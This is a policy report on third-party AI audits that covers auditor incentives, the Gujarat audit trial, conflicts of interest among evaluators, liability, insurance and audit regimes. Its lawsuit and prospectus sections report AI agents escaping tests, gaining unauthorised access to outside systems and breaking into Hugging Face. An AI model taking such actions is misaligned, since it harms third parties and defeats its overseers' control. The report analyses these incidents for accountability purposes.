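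Readers can check a published audit for the warning signs below. A narrow scope is acceptable in an AAL-1 audit if the report states it clearly and the company does not present the result as approval of everything it does.

| Warning sign | What it could conceal |
|---|---|
| The audit covers one product, but the company cites it as proof that the company is safe | Riskier internal models or weak protection of model weights |
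| The company chose the tests or the passing score | Dangers that the company preferred not to measure |
| The report has no expiry date and does not name the model version | Changes made since the audit |
| The report gives no assurance level | Heavy reliance on the company's word |
| The report does not say what access the auditors asked for and failed to get | Missing records |
| The auditors tested safeguards only with simple attacks | Failure against a skilled attacker |
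| The report leaves out the company's objections and the auditors' replies | Findings softened under pressure |
| The company does not name the auditor | A lack of expertise or a conflict of interest |

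## Keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit

A developer that hires its own auditor can replace it. An auditor that writes a harsh report may therefore lose future work, while the outsiders who would benefit from the report pay nothing for it. An auditor with a reputation for leniency may even attract clients.

### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose a developer will bring its auditor $10 million in future profit, and a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing that client. A harsh report then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a false clean report has a 5% chance of discovery, honesty is more profitable only if discovery would cost the auditor more than $5 million ÷ 0.05, or $100 million, in fines, damages and lost business. In general, the penalty must exceed *qV*/*d*, where *V* is the value of the client, *q* the chance that a harsh report loses it and *d* the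 chance of discovery.

Few AI auditors have $100 million to lose, so the judgment-proof problem applies to them as well as to developers. Reputation may not be enough to keep them honest either. An auditor with five clients worth $10 million each would lose only $50 million if all five left after a scandal.

The $100 million figure leaves out smaller temptations, such as the $200,000 an auditor might save by skipping some tests. If the developer can neither choose nor drop the auditor, only these temptations remain, and a penalty of just over $4 million is enough to deter them. If someone also repeats a sample of the auditor's work, raising the chance of discovery to 20%, the necessary penalty falls to about $1 million. If the developer still controlled the hiring, the same checks would lower the penalty only from $100 million to $25 million.

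Auditors that charge nothing face a version of the same problem, in which *V* is future access. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test its future models, which puts pressure on them to soften their findings.

### A trial with polluting factories

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Plants chose and paid their auditors. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

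Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
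- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. But repeat measurements showed that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

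The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. Some cheating continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while only 14% of repeat measurements fell in that range.

Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported honestly. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the drop was only 0.11 standard deviations. The reduction came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically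 significant.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of its responses when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but fewer than 10% when a plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed.

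The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the bonuses began at the same time for every plant in the new system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whose work wasn't checked could take a higher fee and do no more work, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

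The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and a tentative estimate puts its benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the assignments. Plants now pay a fixed fee.

### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the trial's first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluators and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess its safety. If three organisations can audit a frontier developer, random assignment will send each of them back to the same developer every few years, so the developer has reason to stay on good terms with all three.

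Auditors also need time to learn a complicated company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. A fixed three-year term would let an auditor use what it had learned and prevent the developer from dismissing the auditor early because of a harsh report.

Repeating an auditor's work is harder in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney using the same method. Two AI auditors may design different tests, and the developer may change the model between audits. A second team could repeat some of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the model, but the developer would have to keep that copy available. OpenAI had not done so in the case METR investigated.

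Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, whereas California can fine a developer at most $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. Before the reform, auditors in Gujarat committed a great deal of fraud. AI evaluators are not known to invent results on anything like that scale, so a similar reform might improve their reports less.

### Credit ratings and the fall of Arthur Andersen

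Training more auditors would make random assignment more useful, but more competition can make audits worse if companies still choose their own auditors. Companies pay credit rating agencies to assess how likely the companies are to repay their debts. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

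As Fitch's market share grew, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and these ratings became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. One explanation is that an agency stays honest to protect its future profits, and competition reduces those profits. By this reasoning, an auditor facing more competition would also lose less if its dishonesty were discovered.

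The study was observational, so something else could have caused the decline. Becker and Milbourn considered whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict. But accounting data predicted defaults just as well in those industries, which makes this explanation less likely.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had far more to lose than any AI auditor has. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, together less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen staff destroyed documents related to the audit. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

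Arthur Andersen as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for one client, but the partners who handled Enron had much to gain from keeping the account. An assessment of an auditor's incentives should therefore consider what the people who write the report stand to gain and lose. Andersen's collapse also left only four large accounting firms, which made it harder to threaten any of them with closure. If only three organisations could audit frontier AI developers, a regulator would have the same difficulty from the start.

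Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private, non-profit body decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Inspections make bad audits more likely to be discovered, and fines can punish a firm without destroying it. The act also restricts the other services an auditor can sell to a client, so each client is worth less to its auditor. These changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of inspections.

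Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

### Who else could pay and choose

AI evaluators currently rely on philanthropy and payments from developers. Insurers, regulators or business customers in high-stakes industries could pay for audits instead, or an independent body could collect a levy from the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues, who discuss these alternatives in an appendix to their proposal, think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But they recommend more research before anyone settles on a model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives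 work.

| Arrangement | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | An auditor's fee does not depend on pleasing one developer | Developers may leave a voluntary pool |
| Assignment by a third party | Developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor | There may be few auditors to assign |
| Public funding | Auditors do not need the industry's money | A government may cut the budget or protect a national champion |
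| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if it underestimates a risk | Insurers have little reason to look for harm they do not cover |
| Cooling-off periods | A developer cannot immediately reward an auditor with a job | Fewer experts are available |
| An auditor of auditors | Someone is more likely to discover a bad audit | Developers may still choose and pay |

A 0.1% levy on an industry with revenue of $100 billion a year would raise $100 million, enough for 50 audits at $2 million each. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent operator, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The fund would set entry requirements for assessors, such as strong security of their own and experience attacking models to find flaws. The plan also calls for rules covering the whole profession,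 on the grounds that money alone is not enough.

Changing who pays the auditor does not guarantee that the payer wants accurate findings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because companies want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. A business that has already built its products on an AI model might be just as unhappy to learn that the model is unsafe.

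In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse that would combine several of these arrangements. It would accredit auditors, oversee their work, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and the Federation expects this to make it harder for them to provide neutral technical oversight themselves. It therefore wants Congress to give government a role in supervising private auditors. But political pressure could also affect the clearinghouse, especially if officials could influence which auditor it assigned.

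Because the fee is opt-in, developers keep some power over auditors by being able to leave the clearinghouse. Suppose five auditors share the clearinghouse's work equally, and a harsh report still has a 50% chance of driving away a developer worth $10 million in future profit. The auditor that wrote the report would lose only a fifth of that profit, so the penalty needed to keep it honest would fall from $100 million to $20 million. If developers could not leave, the auditor would not face even that loss.

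Public funding already supports some evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. It does not need developers' money, but it still depends on them for access to models before release, and only a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period when people move between developers and auditors. An evaluator who hopes for a much better-paid job at a developer has a reason to be lenient, whoever pays for the audit. But a long ban would rule out many of the few people who understand frontier models. A narrower rule could bar people only from auditing a recent employer or joining a company they had just audited.

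The same proposal recommends that a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB oversee the auditors. The government would approve the non-profit's standards. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but it would also need lesser penalties, such as fines or closer supervision, because removing one of three qualified auditors would hurt the developers and the public who rely on them.

### The dispute over who is independent

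Governments have begun to rely on evaluators before settling these questions. California, for example, passed a law in September 2026 to create a registry of evaluators, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Much of the argument about evaluators' independence concerns METR.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies. It does use the companies' models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens". Its rules on donations were once looser. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR founder Elizabeth Barnes was open to gifts from developers' employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of METR's funding. Barnes acknowledged that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives" and said that several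 developers also gave it free access for research unrelated to any particular evaluation.

Free access for testing a model should be treated differently from free access for other research. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, just as an accountant has to see a client's books. Free access for other research is closer to a gift, and a developer could withdraw it after a harsh report. A pooled fund could pay for that research instead.

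Personal ties are harder to remove. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out evaluators with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating their models.

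Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides the METR team with offices and equipment, and can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

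The criticism extends to other evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that most members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network of organisations with ties to the industry and to effective altruist donors. It cites a chief executive who previously worked at both OpenAI and a grant-making charity. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the forum's standard terms, fails to catch recent employment and pending job offers, treats family ties leniently, and leaves donors' stakes in AI companies undisclosed, among other gaps.

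In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. It acknowledges that its list of conditions is incomplete and says that such conditions should increasingly be codified and enforced. The Forum also recommends embedding several evaluator organisations, but this may add less independence than it appears to if most of the available organisations share donors and former colleagues.

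These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. Donors who fear a catastrophe might favour alarming findings, while friends and potential employers at a developer might favour reassuring ones. These biases may not cancel out, because an evaluator could be hard on one company and easy on another. Such ties are a reason to have someone else check an evaluator's findings, but they do not show that the findings are wrong.

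The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work.

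Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, so it stands to gain from such rules. Another audit firm, A-LIGN, also asks for rules in its commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), partly to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Evidence from Gujarat supports this self-interested argument, since the usual price of an audit there had fallen below the cost of doing it properly. But rules on qualifications can also exclude competitors. Requiring formal accreditation, for instance, could favour established firms over non-profits that know more about dangerous abilities. Desai accepts that audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that costs must not shut out smaller developers.

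Commercial firms have long experience with formal independence rules, but they usually depend on fees from the companies they assess. Non-profit evaluators depend less on those fees and more on access, donors and personal connections. Each group has reason to favour rules that are strictest about the other's conflicts of interest. The forum's letter would bar evaluators that have other significant business with a developer, which could exclude a firm that also sells certificates to that developer. A regulator should therefore consult both groups but write the rules itself, and have each group repeat a sample of the other's work.

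## Using liability and insurance to make developers pay for risk

An honest audit changes a developer's behaviour only if bad findings have consequences for the developer. In Gujarat, the pollution regulator could penalise polluters. For AI, courts could make developers pay for harm, and insurers could charge riskier developers more.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a *negligence* rule, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it was careless, while under *strict liability* it pays regardless. A court may consider a developer careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. American courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

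Strict liability and negligence can both produce the right spending on safety if the developer can pay for all the harm. In the earlier example, society's best choice was to spend $150 million, which left $50 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would spend the same amount because it would have to pay for any remaining harm. A developer liable only for negligence would also spend $150 million if courts set that as the standard of care.

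Strict liability and negligence can lead the developer to different decisions about whether to release the system. Suppose the system would earn the developer $170 million and benefit nobody else. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $200 million in safety spending and damages, so it abandons the system. Under negligence, it pays only the $150 million in safety spending, so it releases a system that costs society more than it is worth.

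Negligence also does not reward precautions that courts cannot see. If a court can judge only the first $100 million of safety work, such as standard tests, the developer has no legal reason to pay for more. The chance of an accident is then about 0.14% instead of 0.05%, and expected harm is $135 million instead of $50 million. This offsets some of the advantage negligence has when a developer could not pay for all the harm.

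The European Union has moved towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim under it, so a company hacked by an AI agent would have to rely on another law.

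### Making near misses expensive

Ordinary liability doesn't work well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, because the developer couldn't pay the full damages. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. They would also award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

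Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a system with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The developer could pay only $10 billion of that, so it ignores the other $990 billion, which amounts to $990 million of expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident first. Punitive damages of $4.95 billion ($990 million ÷ 0.2) for the minor accident would add the missing $990 million to the developer's expected costs, and the developer would be able to pay them.

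If the minor accident had only a 5% chance of happening, the award would have to be $19.8 billion, twice what the developer owns. The proposal therefore depends on warning accidents being fairly common. They must also share a cause with the catastrophe, or the developer could avoid the penalty without making the catastrophe less likely. Such damages would also require compulsory incident reporting, because a developer would have a strong reason to hide near misses.

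Courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates would differ by large factors. American law also usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. If the minor accident caused $5 million of harm, the award in the example would be 990 times that.

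Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems that could do more harm. An insurer could then pay damages that the developer could not, and would have its own money at risk. A developer with $10 billion whose system could cause a $100 billion accident would need $90 billion of coverage. Nobody sells that much, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban.

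### Objections to wider liability

Causation is the hardest thing for many victims to prove. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the developer can argue that the criminal chose to do harm and would have written the software with a rival's model anyway. Higher damages can make up for some failures of proof. If victims could trace only one accident in four to the developer responsible, awards of four times the harm would make the developer's expected payments equal the harm it caused. But higher damages won't help if victims of a certain kind of harm can never prove its cause.

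The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot see how people use it, restore safeguards that someone has removed, or withdraw it after an accident. Strict liability might therefore end the release of capable open models, along with the research and competition they support. A court could instead hold the person who removed the safeguards liable, but that person may be anonymous or have no money. The case for making the original developer pay is strongest when the safeguards are easy to remove and the danger was obvious before release.

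Liability can also drive useful products off the market, as it did with vaccines in the 1980s. Lawsuits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of its three American makers to stop selling it. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress created a scheme that limits lawsuits against the makers and compensates injured people without proof of fault, using a tax on each dose. The same could happen to an AI system that gives good medical advice to millions of people and bad advice to a few. But vaccines go through strict testing and approval before sale, which makes it safer to weaken liability afterwards.

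### The insurer as a private regulator

Insurance can weaken these incentives through moral hazard, but it can also strengthen them. An insurer pays for the accidents it covers, so it has reason to refuse careless customers, inspect the others, require safeguards and charge more for greater risk. Since the 1860s, the American insurer Hartford Steam Boiler has inspected the boilers it insures. More recently, cyber insurers have required customers to use multi-factor authentication.

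Suppose an insurer sells a developer $50 million of cover for a year. It estimates a 2% chance of a loss that uses up the full amount, so it expects to pay out $1 million. If the developer passes an audit and the insurer lowers its estimate to 1%, the expected payout falls to $500,000. The insurer would therefore cut the annual premium by at most $500,000, leaving aside any saving on the capital it must hold.

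The premium discount may be smaller than the cost of the audit. An AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer would probably cost at least $1 million. If the audit lowered the annual premium by one percentage point of the amount insured, the developer would need at least $100 million of cover to recoup the cost of a yearly audit. Insurers may therefore do more to encourage cheap checks on companies that use AI than to encourage deep audits of the companies that build it.

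An audit can also lower a developer's premium without making anything safer. Suppose half of developers have a 1% annual chance of a $50 million loss and half have a 3% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone for a 2% risk, or $1 million a year in expected losses. After an audit, the safe half pay for $500,000 of expected losses and the risky half for $1.5 million. Harm falls only if the risky developers then reduce their risk, and they have a financial reason to match the safe half if doing so costs less than $1 million a year.

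An insurer cares about losses only up to the limit of its policy. If an accident would do $1 billion of harm, cutting its annual probability from 2% to 1% is worth $10 million a year to society, but an insurer with a $50 million policy limit saves only $500,000 a year. Private regulation by insurers will therefore be weakest for the largest accidents, unless policy limits are large too.

### What insurers cover

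Most ordinary business insurance policies were written without AI in mind, but companies have generally assumed they cover it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI as policies come up for renewal. CSIS regards this as a lost opportunity, because companies seeking lower premiums would otherwise adopt better safety practices and help turn them into industry standards.

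Insurers can now exclude AI risks with standard wording. Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. AIG also asked American regulators to approve exclusions in 2025, though it said it had no plans to use them yet.

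Other policies cover AI losses only up to a low limit, which a buyer who checked only the policy's overall limit would miss. A broker at Lockton told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that a policy with $5 million of cover might pay only $25,000 for losses from AI.

Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap, mainly for companies that use AI. Armilla, which sells through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses how well an AI tool works, then covers legal claims that arise if the tool performs worse than expected. A policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not if it had always been 85%. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company uses audits against its AIUC-1 standard to decide whether to insure an AI agent. All three therefore require test results from the system itself, not just a company's written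 policies on AI.

Frontier developers' insurance cover is much smaller than the claims they may face. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon, although sources disputed the figure. That amount would pay for 0.3% of a $100 billion accident. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company's share prospectus also discloses uncapped promises to cover customers' losses and rising costs for insuring its directors and officers.

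### Why a catastrophe is hard to insure

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. They can use expert forecasts instead, but an insurer that thinks the annual risk is between 0.01% and 1% will either base its premium on the higher figure or refuse to offer coverage.

AI may also cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and every customer has a 1% chance of a full loss in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than twice that is below 0.2%. But if every customer relies on the same AI model, one flaw could cause all 1,000 losses together. The insurer would still pay $100 million a year on average, but with a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the insurance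 industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

Losses from the largest AI accidents could exceed what all insurers together can pay. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of roughly $1 trillion in 2024, and they need it for hurricanes, fires and everything else they cover. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says insurers may lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

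The richest developers could pay for some very large accidents themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, enough on paper to pay for the $100 billion accident in the worked example but only a fraction of a $1 trillion one. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, so its suppliers would compete with victims for the money.

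### How nuclear power found cover

American insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they could offer nuclear plants only $60 million of liability cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government and capped total liability at $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry.

The present US system for nuclear liability has two layers. Each site buys $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, all US reactor owners must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Beyond that, the owners owe nothing, and Congress must decide how to help the remaining victims. In a serious accident, owners give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

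This arrangement made insurance available, and it gives each owner a financial interest in every other owner's safety. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. The insurance pool paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet drawn on the second layer.

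The cap on nuclear liability shifts the largest losses to victims and taxpayers and weakens the incentive to take care. In a $100 billion accident, a reactor's owner would directly pay victims only about 0.2% of the harm, though it would also lose its plant. Safety therefore has to come mostly from inspections and from a federal regulator that licenses every reactor. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap's value to the industry was less than 1% of the cost of nuclear power, but that estimate assumes catastrophic accidents are as rare as regulators believe.

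A comparable AI pool would have few members. If five developers each promised to pay $10 billion after an accident, $50 billion would be available to victims, far more than any insurer offers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments require insurance against catastrophes rather than routine losses, encourage a specialised insurer or mutual, and forbid developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer they own alone. Members would have good reason to inspect one another, but inspections could expose trade secrets to rivals. If governments copied the nuclear cap on liability without a regulator that can refuse a licence, developers would have less incentive to be careful.

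### The first tests in court

Several lawsuits against OpenAI will test how far existing law reaches. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harm that it attributes to ChatGPT. Its claims include both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued over the break-in at Hugging Face. California sued over the same attack on 16 November.

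| Claim | What the plaintiff must establish | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| California: unfair competition | OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | OpenAI's statements about safety may be too vague to be false |
| California: public nuisance | OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the community shares | Most of the harm so far fell on one company |
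| LASST: computer crime | OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused access to them, without permission | OpenAI may not have known, and LASST must show a loss of its own |
| Florida: negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this caused harm | A user's own decisions came between the chatbot and the harm |
| Florida: strict liability | ChatGPT is a product whose defect caused harm | A court may decide that it is a service, not a product |

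California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted one for each of 100,000 misled customers, each would owe $250 million. There is precedent for the second approach. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, mostly by counting individual marketing communications.

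California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply may not help much. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios even though most of the industry lacked them too. And if every lab knew that agents could escape from tests, the danger was easier to foresee.

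The LASST suit relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is difficult if its staff did not know what the agents were doing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the suit "completely without merit." The suit asks the court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could change OpenAI's testing even if the damages were small.

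Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The computing power could help other potential victims, but a public request has no legal force.

Florida also wants Altman to pay personally. The state's Attorney General accuses him of reckless and wilful conduct, and would have to prove it with evidence about his own decisions. Personal liability could influence executives who would otherwise lose little when their company pays, though it might also make them reluctant to put doubts about safety in writing.

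Anthropic's prospectus may also matter in court. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investors, who can sue if a prospectus contains a materially false statement or leaves out something important. Investors generally do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A warning can be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

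Anthropic has told investors in writing that its models could act harmfully without human intervention. That disclosure could also help an accident victim sue the company for negligence, because the victim would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. The victim would still need to identify a reasonable precaution that Anthropic failed to take and show that it would have prevented the harm.

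## Choosing between voluntary pledges, approved verifiers and mandatory audits

A court decides how careful a developer should have been only after someone has been harmed. A government that wants checks before then can ask developers to pledge to hire auditors, approve verifiers that developers may choose to use, or require audits by law. In 2026 the White House tried voluntary pledges, California tried approved verifiers, and Illinois tried mandatory audits.

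### Buying oversight from a private regulator

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets* for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, but not the methods for achieving them. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators, and every developer must choose a licensed regulator and buy oversight from it. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and checks that they follow them. The government monitors the private regulators and revokes the licence of any whose clients do not achieve the required outcomes.

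Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise to keep up with AI, while an industry that regulates itself is not accountable to the public. They also argue that competition would reward private regulators that found cheaper and better ways to control risk.

A scheme of approved verifiers needs outcomes that a government can measure. Car crashes are common enough to count, but an AI catastrophe may have no precedent, so a government would have to use a substitute, such as the share of skilled attacks that get past a model's safeguards. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The frontier market is also very small. With six developers, a verifier that offends one loses a sixth of its possible customers.

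### How verifiers can compete to be lenient

Developers may choose the least demanding verifier, and a licence does not guarantee that a verifier is careful. European medical device makers have long chosen and paid their own government-approved verifiers. One of these, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality controls of PIP, a French breast implant maker that was secretly using industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and the EU later made unannounced inspections compulsory.

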